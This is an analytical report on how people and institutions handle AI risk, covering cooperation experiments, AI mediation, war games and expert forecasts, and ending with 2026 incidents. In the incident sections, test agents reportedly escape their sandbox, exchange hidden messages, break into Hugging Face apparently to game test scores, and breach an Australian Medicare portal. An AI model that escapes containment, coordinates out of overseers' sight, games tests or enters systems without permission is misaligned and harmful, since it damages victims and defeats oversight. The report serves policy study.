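When people neglect a long-term danger, the harm may fall on others who can't reward or punish them. Hauser, Rand and colleagues studied this problem with a game in *Cooperating with the future* (2014). Five players, called a generation, shared a pool of 100 units that were worth money, and each could take up to 20. If they took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next five players. If they took more, every later generation got nothing. After each generation, there was an 80% chance that another would follow.

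When players decided individually, 68% of them took ten units, their fair share, or less, but this was not enough to sustain the pools. Of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation, only four were still full, and none lasted to the fourth generation.

Hauser and colleagues then had each generation vote. Every player proposed an amount, and all five received the median, or middle, proposal. If the proposals were 5, 10, 10, 20 and 20, everyone got 10 units and the pool survived. With voting, all 20 pools lasted until their games ended.

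Voting let a cooperative majority overrule selfish players, and it also led more players to cooperate. A rough calculation can separate the two effects. Suppose that cooperative players always take 10 units and selfish ones always take 20. Without a vote, all five players have to cooperate, which happens about 15% of the time if each has a 68% chance of cooperating. With a vote, three cooperative players are enough, which happens about 81% of the time. The share of cooperators also rose to 88% under the voting rule, probably because players no longer feared that others would exploit them. At that share, a generation contains at least three cooperators almost 99% of the time. More of the improvement in this calculation therefore comes from the rule itself than from the increase in cooperation.

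The result depends on everyone having to obey the vote. In another version of the game, three of the five players had to follow the median of their own votes, while the other two took as much as they wanted. Hauser and colleagues used real players' decisions to simulate 10,000 pools. After 15 generations, about 84% of the pools survived when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5% when it bound only three players.

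Voting also worked less well when saving the pool required a larger sacrifice. Each time the researchers lowered the safe limit by ten units, the chance that a generation would preserve the pool fell by about 15 percentage points. The players always knew exactly where the limit was, and Barrett and Dannenberg's results give some reason to doubt that a vote would work as well if players were unsure of it, although a binding vote removes much of the temptation to leave the sacrifice to others.

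Hauser and colleagues also found that more democratic countries tend to have more sustainable energy policies, even after allowing for income, corruption and several other differences. This fits the experiment but is much weaker evidence, because democracies differ from other countries in many other ways. Voters in national elections also choose among parties with positions on many issues, while the players in the experiment voted on a single number.

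Punishment can also help protect later players. Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, let members of a generation punish one another for contributing too little to something that would benefit only later generations. Groups without punishment seldom contributed enough. Punishment helped only partly, and later generations could not punish earlier ones.

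### Using AI to find agreement

Some researchers hope that AI can help large numbers of people settle their disagreements faster. Google DeepMind built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to mediate discussions of political and social questions. Participants write down their opinions, and a language model drafts several statements that the group might accept. Another model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the system chooses one that should have wide support. The participants then criticise this statement, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it.

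In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator with 5,734 people. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The statements also included minority views instead of only repeating the majority view. Groups were less divided after AI mediation, but groups whose members only read one another's opinions were not.

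A preference of 56% to 44% is modest, but a program can mediate thousands of discussions at once, and there are few trained human mediators. Agreeing on a paragraph is still much easier than agreeing on who should pay for something. Participants in this study gave up nothing when they endorsed a statement, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's students had to pay to keep their promises, and most fell short when they didn't know how many chips the group needed. Tessler and colleagues also warned that such a discussion is fair only if participants are representative of the public and take part in good faith.

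There is less evidence about whether these systems work outside such tests. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* notes that despite much speculation and many demonstrations, researchers have done relatively little to measure how well language models support deliberation. Getting people to take part may also be difficult. In a 2025 study, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch surveyed roughly 1,850 people in Germany about joining a public discussion. Those who were told that AI would help run it were less willing to take part and expected the discussion to be worse. If people who distrust AI stay away, the system may find common ground only among those who take part.

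### Racing to build AI around a table

War games about AI pose a harder problem, in which players have different aims, keep secrets and can invent their own moves. In Intelligence Rising, one of the longest-running, teams play the American and Chinese governments and AI companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. They choose research and policies, negotiate with one another and respond to events, while facilitators work out the consequences.

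By 2024 the facilitators had run 43 games over four years, and they reviewed them for patterns. Races between teams tended to make the world less stable. Governments and companies found it hard to reconcile their interests. Teams often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, because a team that could steal a rival's technology did not have to develop it. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the direction of a game.

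These patterns come mainly from what the facilitators remembered and thought important. The 43 games had no comparison group, and they were not independent tests because they had similar rules and overlapping facilitators. The rules also build in some of the results. If the designers decide that a hurried team is more likely to build dangerous AI, races will tend to end badly. The games are better evidence of how people behave once they believe they are in such a race. In particular, players wanted agreements but repeatedly found they could not rely on them.

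The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 of its own exercises to write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly automates AI research. In its games, one player usually takes the part of the AI systems. That player's idea of what an advanced AI would want can decide the outcome, although experts disagree about what it would want. Other choices also affect the result. One game began with an American government that was unusually competent and worried about AI and that led an international agreement to pause. One participant thought the Chinese team had been less bold than it could have been and might have done better by pressing for a deal early. Another player complained that these games depend on how quickly the person in charge can judge an unusual move.

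Animal welfare campaigners have adapted the exercise. *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a session in Warsaw in September 2025, where 19 leaders of the movement played governments, AI companies, meat producers, funders and journalists over four rounds. Moves by the great powers and threats to the food supply repeatedly pushed animal welfare aside. Mass protests achieved little, because governments cracked down on them and cared more about unrest during a possible war. The organisers called their starting scenario amateurish, so the details mean little. But the session illustrates a weakness in Lindblom's defence of muddling through, which relies on every important interest having a watchdog. Animal welfare had active watchdogs in the game, but the players with power had no time to listen to them.

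### Two hours in a simulated crisis

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has studied how a government might respond after something has gone wrong. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Each two-hour exercise was designed for ten to 16 people, who played senior American officials advising the president.

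In the first turn, a huge cyberattack is under way and the government can't tell who is responsible. By the second turn, about a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through the world's computer networks for unknown reasons, and they control some robots, drones, and water and power systems.

Participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system, and many of these responses were incompatible. Retaliating against China, for instance, would make it harder to get China's help against a rogue AI. Participants therefore considered it very important to find the source quickly. They doubted that the government could do this alone, since most AI experts work for private companies and the owners of the affected networks hold much of the information.

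Many participants thought it might be almost impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread as far as the scenario assumed. They wanted secure communications, backup systems for essential services, and a plan for finding infected machines and shutting them down. They said the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry it out. A government can't build these things in the week between the two turns, so its response lag would depend mostly on what it had done beforehand.

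The designers chose the attack, its cause and how far it spread, so the exercise is not evidence that such an attack is likely. Four short sessions also can't establish which response works, because nobody knows how real AI agents would react. But the sessions can expose decisions that officials have not thought about. Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for much law to be made in advance. They are in effect asking how a government that makes policy this way could prepare for the next crisis.

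Exercises have identified real weaknesses before. In 2019 the American health department ran Crimson Contagion, a simulated flu pandemic that began in China. Officials were confused about who was in charge, and they found that the country could not quickly produce enough protective equipment and medicine. COVID-19 exposed similar problems within months, which shows that finding a weakness does not ensure that it gets fixed. Crimson Contagion is also one striking success among many exercises, and people rarely count the ones about disasters that never came.

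### Where the two methods agree

Laboratory experiments and war games have opposite faults, so a pattern found in both is more credible than one found in either alone. The clearest such pattern is that agreements were hard to sustain when people had no way to hold others to them, even though many wanted to cooperate. Students broke their pledges when they could gain by cheating, pools collapsed when two of five players could ignore a vote, and teams in Intelligence Rising had trouble maintaining their agreements. The two sets of findings are not completely independent, because many people who design AI war games know the theory behind the experiments and may write it into their rules.

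Both methods also suggest that people need to know what kind of danger they face before they can act together. Barrett and Dannenberg's students knew the odds exactly and still failed, because an uncertain threshold gave them an incentive to rely on others. RAND's participants seemed willing to act but did not know against whom. More accurate information about AI might let people identify whom to act against without removing the incentive to rely on others.

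These results support the insufficiency claim only in part. Hauser's voting rule requires no new form of government within a country, where laws that bind every company are ordinary, but a vote that bound every country would be radical social change. Barrett and Dannenberg pointed to a less drastic way to make cooperation worthwhile, in which treaty members restrict trade with nonmembers, as the Montreal Protocol did. If an outsider would lose more from the restrictions than it gains from free riding, each country has its own reason to join, provided it expects enough others to join. For AI, members would need to control something that outsiders could not easily make, such as the most advanced chips.

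## Expert surveys and forecasts

No experiment can show when a transformative technology will arrive or how likely it is to end in disaster, so researchers who want numbers have to ask people for their judgement. The answers vary enormously with how the question is worded and who is asked.

### The chance of AGI by 2051 or 2076

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel that includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The institute also questions superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events over short periods. In April and May 2026 it asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional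 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system could cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

The median expert gave this an 80% chance. The median forecast, assuming it does happen, was 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each figure by 0.8 gives overall chances of very roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These are approximate because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. On these figures, AGI will probably not arrive by 2051 but probably will by 2076. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a central date of 2047.

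The institute also asked directly about AI's effect on society, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver to rate how important AI would be by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would matter about as much as electricity, and another 35% chance that it would matter at least as much as agriculture. The second figure is surprisingly high compared with a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. A few very high answers can pull an average above the median, which may explain part of the difference. Some experts may also expect AI to transform society without meeting such a strict definition of AGI.

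The medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Why the dates range from 2027 to 2098

Three other groups publish well-known forecasts. The research group AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. The website Metaculus combines predictions from anyone who wants to make them. The AI Futures Project models the speed of AI research, most recently in the post *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

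| Forecast | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms top professionals in every desk job at an acceptable cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines could take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | One system passes a fixed set of tests | 2032 |
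| Lifland and colleagues | An AI company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

Both AI Impacts dates come from one survey, described in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines could do every task by 2042, they could also do every occupation by then. Yet the researchers put the second event 56 years later, and the survey team could not fully explain the gap. Estimates also depend on whether respondents name the year when an event becomes 50% likely or give the probability of the event by a particular year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that such changes in framing can move estimates by ten to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

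Only about 10% of the people invited to take the AI Impacts survey replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The survey was conducted in December 2024, but its results appeared only in September 2026. The trend across surveys is more informative than any single estimate. The central estimate for machines doing every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

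Metaculus gives an earlier date partly because its tests are narrower, and a system could pass them all and still be unable to replace an accountant. To count as general AI, a system has to hold a long conversation without revealing that it is a machine, answer exam questions, write short programs and assemble a model car.

The AI Futures Project makes a narrower forecast, of when AI research itself will be automated. The method it used in August is sensitive to a few uncertain inputs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) starts from an estimate of how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, thought that AI doubled their speed, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that companies would no longer need human programmers once work went 20 times as fast. The gain then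 has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. The result is 33 months if AI now makes programmers only 1.2 times as fast, or 15 months if the gain instead doubles every three and a half months.

The AI Futures Project has repeatedly revised its forecasts. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's central date earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, the whole group concluded that AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

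The main reason for that last change was a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a speedup by November had been less than 4%. But METR would not have been surprised if the total were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and at the low end AI's contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought the group had moved in the right direction but put the chance for 2027 below 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting.

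Surveys, prediction markets and computing models have all shifted towards earlier dates for AGI, and Sarma and colleagues give weight to this agreement. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forecasters see the same new AI models and read one another's work. Sarma and colleagues also point out that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to check any method against.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

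The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament from June to October 2022 to find out whether people who disagreed about the risk of catastrophe could persuade one another (*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). They first made forecasts alone, then argued in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. The institute rewarded written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Questions about outcomes as distant as 2100 could not be resolved in time to award prizes, so on those the institute also scored people on how well they predicted one another's answers.

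Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the definitions in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction included any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
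| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.4% |

The experts and superforecasters differed by about a factor of two on catastrophe in general but about a factor of six on AI. Months of argument barely changed either group's forecasts, possibly because the two groups did not engage seriously with each other. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusual.

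The Forecasting Research Institute tested that explanation with a smaller group of 22 people in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Both groups spent weeks looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but their estimates again hardly changed. They seem to have started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought predicting the end of humanity required extraordinary evidence, while the concerned participants thought building something cleverer than people was dangerous unless somebody proved otherwise. The disagreement shrank when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, so it was partly about timing.

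Waiting will not settle the disagreement soon either. If the risk is the same every year, a 20% chance of catastrophe between 2023 and 2100 implies about a 95% chance of reaching 2040 without one. If no catastrophe had happened by then, someone who initially thought the two camps equally likely to be right would be only about 51% confident in the sceptics.

The result of combining their forecasts also depends on the averaging method. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. Averaging the odds geometrically, which gives less weight to the higher figure, produces about 1.7%. A government that wanted to act on a combined expert forecast would have to choose between numbers that differ by a factor of about six.

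The later rounds connect the risk to the speed of progress. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity, both if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and if it is rapid.

| Progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

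In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that even the panel's slowest scenario described something close to AGI, so respondents could not choose one in which progress stalls.

Even the 10% figure equals only about 0.14% a year, far below the roughly 4.5% a year that would make a catastrophe likely within 50 years. These forecasts therefore give the two-outcome claim little support over that period. But they cover only deaths, not a lasting loss of human control.

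AI Impacts asks a broader question, about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and sets no deadline. According to Portfolio, the median answer was 10% and the average 18.3%. About a quarter of the researchers gave 25% or more. The median had been 5% a year earlier.

Survey results depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people arriving at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer of about 50% to a nearly identical question. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already, and researchers who choose to answer a survey about AI risk may differ from their colleagues in the same way, though probably less.

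Forecasts of smaller disasters agree more closely. The institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, would come by 2031, which makes the overall chance by then about 16%. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports an MIT AI Risk Initiative study in which more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance, without further safeguards, of more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years.

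### What experts expect of institutions

Few surveys cover whether governments and other institutions will cope. The closest is a survey of 386 experts by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reported in *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure* (2026). Of the experts, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger part in daily life and key social systems within ten years. Asked about a time when AI is much more advanced, 56% thought it would influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions. About half thought people would be somewhat or very resilient, and about 45% thought they would be only a little resilient or not resilient at all.

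The 386 respondents were not randomly sampled, so their answers cannot be taken to represent experts in general. Even in a random sample of that size, chance alone could shift the results by about five percentage points, which is as large as the difference between the pessimists and the optimists. The question was also about people's resilience, and a society might have resilient citizens but a legislature that cannot act.

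The experts' recommendations are more useful than their percentages. Many argued that individual grit would not be enough and that institutions had to change first. Existing governments could enact most of what the center calls "radical change" through ordinary legislation, including safety audits before release, a right to contest automated decisions, labels on AI-generated content and tax reform. The experts also proposed international limits enforceable on every country, which would be radical.

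The Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts narrower questions whose answers can later be checked. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Those who expected a later date thought that companies would hold back dangerous models voluntarily, or that governments would regulate how people use AI instead of whether companies may release it. The median expert also gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, at least two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. The experts considered this more than twice as likely as an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity this century.

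Experts can worry about these risks and still expect AI to do good. In the institute's spring survey, 57.5% of respondents expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. In a separate survey, reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

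### How earlier predictions turned out

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years above 10%. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that scientific claims must be disprovable. Her objection is fair for any single forecast of this kind, because a 10% chance is compatible with either outcome. But people have long made predictions about technology and disaster, and the dates for many of them have passed.

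Von Neumann correctly predicted that automation and communication would advance enormously by 1980, but he was wrong about climate control and about nuclear energy becoming nearly free. Nuclear power still supplied less than a tenth of the world's electricity that year.

In December 1960, the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told American scientists that if the arms race continued without an agreement and spread to more countries, some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years at most. He called this a certainty. By 1970 the two largest arsenals had grown, and China and France had joined the nuclear powers. Bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed in Spain and Greenland, where conventional explosives in the weapons scattered plutonium, but there had been no accidental or hostile nuclear explosion. Snow's condition was only partly met, because governments had agreed in 1963 to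 ban most kinds of nuclear tests. Still, a decade without such an explosion counts more heavily against his forecast than it would have if he had put the probability at 50%.

Early AI researchers were also overconfident. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

More recent errors have mostly been underestimates of AI progress. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, the Forecasting Research Institute reported. Longterm Wiki's page *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, to the AI advances that occurred. These averages are limited evidence of poor forecasting because they leave out the advances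 that did not occur. Someone who gives 10% to each of 100 events, ten of which then happen, has judged the odds perfectly but still gave only 10% to every event that happened.

The panel's recent forecasts provide a cleaner test. In spring 2026 the institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a human expert needs. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by year's end. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

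Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with actual progress. He found that superforecasters had underestimated the pace most and AI experts had underestimated it by less, while the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. He suggested that a good rule would have been to expect whatever a company leader promised in six months to take between six and 18 months. The result supports Todd's own 2025 argument that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, though he also scored his own forecasts as too slow.

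This record is a reason to raise the panel's 40% estimate on timing somewhat, because the panel's members share the habits that made earlier forecasts too slow. It does not justify adopting the AI companies' own dates instead. Most of the resolved questions concern benchmarks and short tasks, where AI can improve quickly without any organisation having to change. Few concern how soon AI will transform a whole economy, and optimism like Simon's has been wrong about that before.

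The record is much less informative about catastrophe. Snow's failed prediction shows that an intelligent and well-informed person can mistake a danger for a certainty, but the danger may still have been large. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the questions that have resolved had no clear relationship to their forecasts of existential risk, so success on near-term questions cannot be used to decide whom to trust.

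Very low estimates are hard to defend on this evidence. A sceptic who thinks there is even a 1% chance that the concerned group's 20% is correct should put the risk at 0.2% or higher, which is above the sceptics' median of 0.12%. Someone who thinks disaster is 95% likely also has to be sure that all the ways of avoiding it, including those nobody has thought of yet, have a combined probability of no more than 5%.

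## How institutions have responded to advanced AI so far

Since the start of 2023, governments and AI companies have been responding to advanced AI itself rather than to forecasts or games about it. The record covers only four years, but its dates are unusually precise, and some of the delays can be measured in days.

AI improved greatly in that time. By METR's measure, GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete half of the software tasks that take an expert about three and a half minutes. An early version of Claude Mythos reached at least 16 hours in March 2026, and METR considers its own tests unreliable beyond that. This is at least a 270-fold increase in three years, or a doubling every four and a half months. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions that people can solve completely, the best AI score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, according to the ARC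 Prize Foundation, which runs the test. Neither test measures danger, but both show how much AI can change during a delay. At METR's pace, the tasks AI can handle become about 1.6 times as long in three months and more than six times as long in a year.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal OpenAI test of their hacking skills. The test environment should have kept the agents off the internet and mostly apart from one another, but they got out, left each other messages and searched other companies' systems for help with the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never planned to release.

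| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI repaired a damaged system, unknowingly clearing the messages, and the agents started again |
| 11 July | The agents entered Hugging Face's main systems |
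| 13 July | Hugging Face shut them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face told the public, without knowing whose agents they were |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI noticed the agents in its own network, connected them to the attack and admitted it |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators published reports |
| 9 September | A senator opened an inquiry |
| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee held a hearing |

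Hugging Face stopped the intrusion in two days and published an account three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own AI tools with much of the detection and analysis. Hugging Face also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI admitted that its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

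OpenAI had much more warning. Its staff saw the first signs more than six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face, and the alarm on 27 June came two weeks before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. The managers who handled the July repairs did not know that agents had been leaving each other messages, although colleagues had seen this in May. The company therefore had the information it needed, but nobody had passed it to the people who could stop the test.

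OpenAI also had automated monitors that read the written reasoning of many of its models, but it had not applied them to these tests. It calculated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitors after the attack, when it knew what to look for.

OpenAI then took the research model out of use, delayed its largest training run and paused some other training for two weeks. It now requires monitoring for all tests and training in which its most capable models use tools. If staff receive a severe alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to stop the activity. The company eventually wants the system to stop the activity in severe cases without waiting for a person, which would cut this part of the response lag from weeks to seconds.

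METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigated separately. METR estimated that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 joined the attack, apparently to manipulate their test scores. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports that the investigators warned that the records were enormous and incomplete, and that they had used AI agents to help read them. They also had to rely on records that OpenAI held. Even so, the public had two detailed accounts within seven weeks of the break-in, which is fast for a serious accident investigation.

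Despite the repairs, there was another escape on 20 September, when an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it used teams of agents to attack its own research environments. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected to the outside, and the company fixed them before restarting on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI then trained its most advanced models without any internet access and said it would keep doing so until it had adequate safeguards, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports. It explained all this in a post on 23 October,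 so outsiders could not judge the repairs before training resumed.

### Eighty-three days before Canberra heard

In the Australian case, the victim did not notice the breach. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent doing research on medical spending tried and failed to get unpublished data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the following months from emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament.

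Three days after the breach, nobody in the Australian government yet knew about the portal. That day, Australia's cyber security agency and its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand publicly warned that AI could make assumptions about cyber risk outdated in "months, not years" (ASD, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement*, 2026).

OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. On 1 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, but the breach did not come up. On 10 September the company emailed an inbox where the public can report security problems. Officials, who check the inbox once a day, read the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after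 the email arrived.

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the government had told the public by 24 September. About 97 days passed between the breach and that report, with OpenAI responsible for the first 83 and the government for the other 14. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done, a delay that better monitoring could shorten. It then waited at least 29 days to tell the victim, although it could have done so in an afternoon.

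At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded that the company should have told those affected much earlier. An opposition politician asked him whether AI had written the notification email. Kwon said he didn't think so but would check. A few days later, Guardian Australia reported that AI had written parts of it, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. Members of parliament also had to rely on the company for answers on more serious points.

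The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but insisted that the incident was serious. The federal police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### Australia changes its mind twice

On 10 November, about two months after OpenAI's Medicare breach, Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. The regulator would be able to penalise companies that broke safety rules, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report incidents quickly. The review also suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

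These were plans, although some coverage described them as rules. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that Australia would make it mandatory to report such incidents immediately. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that the published recommendations only require officials to consider a reporting duty and set no start date. The government expects to introduce a bill in 2027. Until parliament passes such a law, companies decide for themselves whether to report these incidents to Australia, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes.

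This change of policy began before the breach. In September 2024 the same party proposed ten mandatory safeguards for risky uses of AI, and in December 2025 it put them on hold (Johnson, 2025, *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*). A Senate committee published its final report on AI in November 2024, but the Australian Government (2026) did not reply until 1 April 2026, about 16 months later. By METR's measure, the tasks AI could handle became roughly 12 times as long in that time.

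Albanese returned to the idea of national AI laws in July 2026, two months before anyone in his government knew about the portal. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) records that parliament set up a joint committee on AI on 20 August. When the breach became public, the government already had a policy to add to, and the new committee could question OpenAI within weeks. The breach probably made the planned law stricter and more urgent. It is hard to say whether the government would have moved so fast if the breach had come in December 2025.

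### What Washington did

American officials also responded within weeks, mostly by seeking information. In late August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face attack, and other states asked it to preserve documents. On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Altman to open an inquiry, citing "new, disturbing evidence", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, as one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September.

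That day, Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents. Altman declined his invitation to attend. Hawley argued that developers should pay for damage their systems cause, and the senators disagreed about whether slowing AI development would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The day before, an advocacy group had sued OpenAI under California's law against unauthorised computer access. The group sought a court order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and did not ask for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

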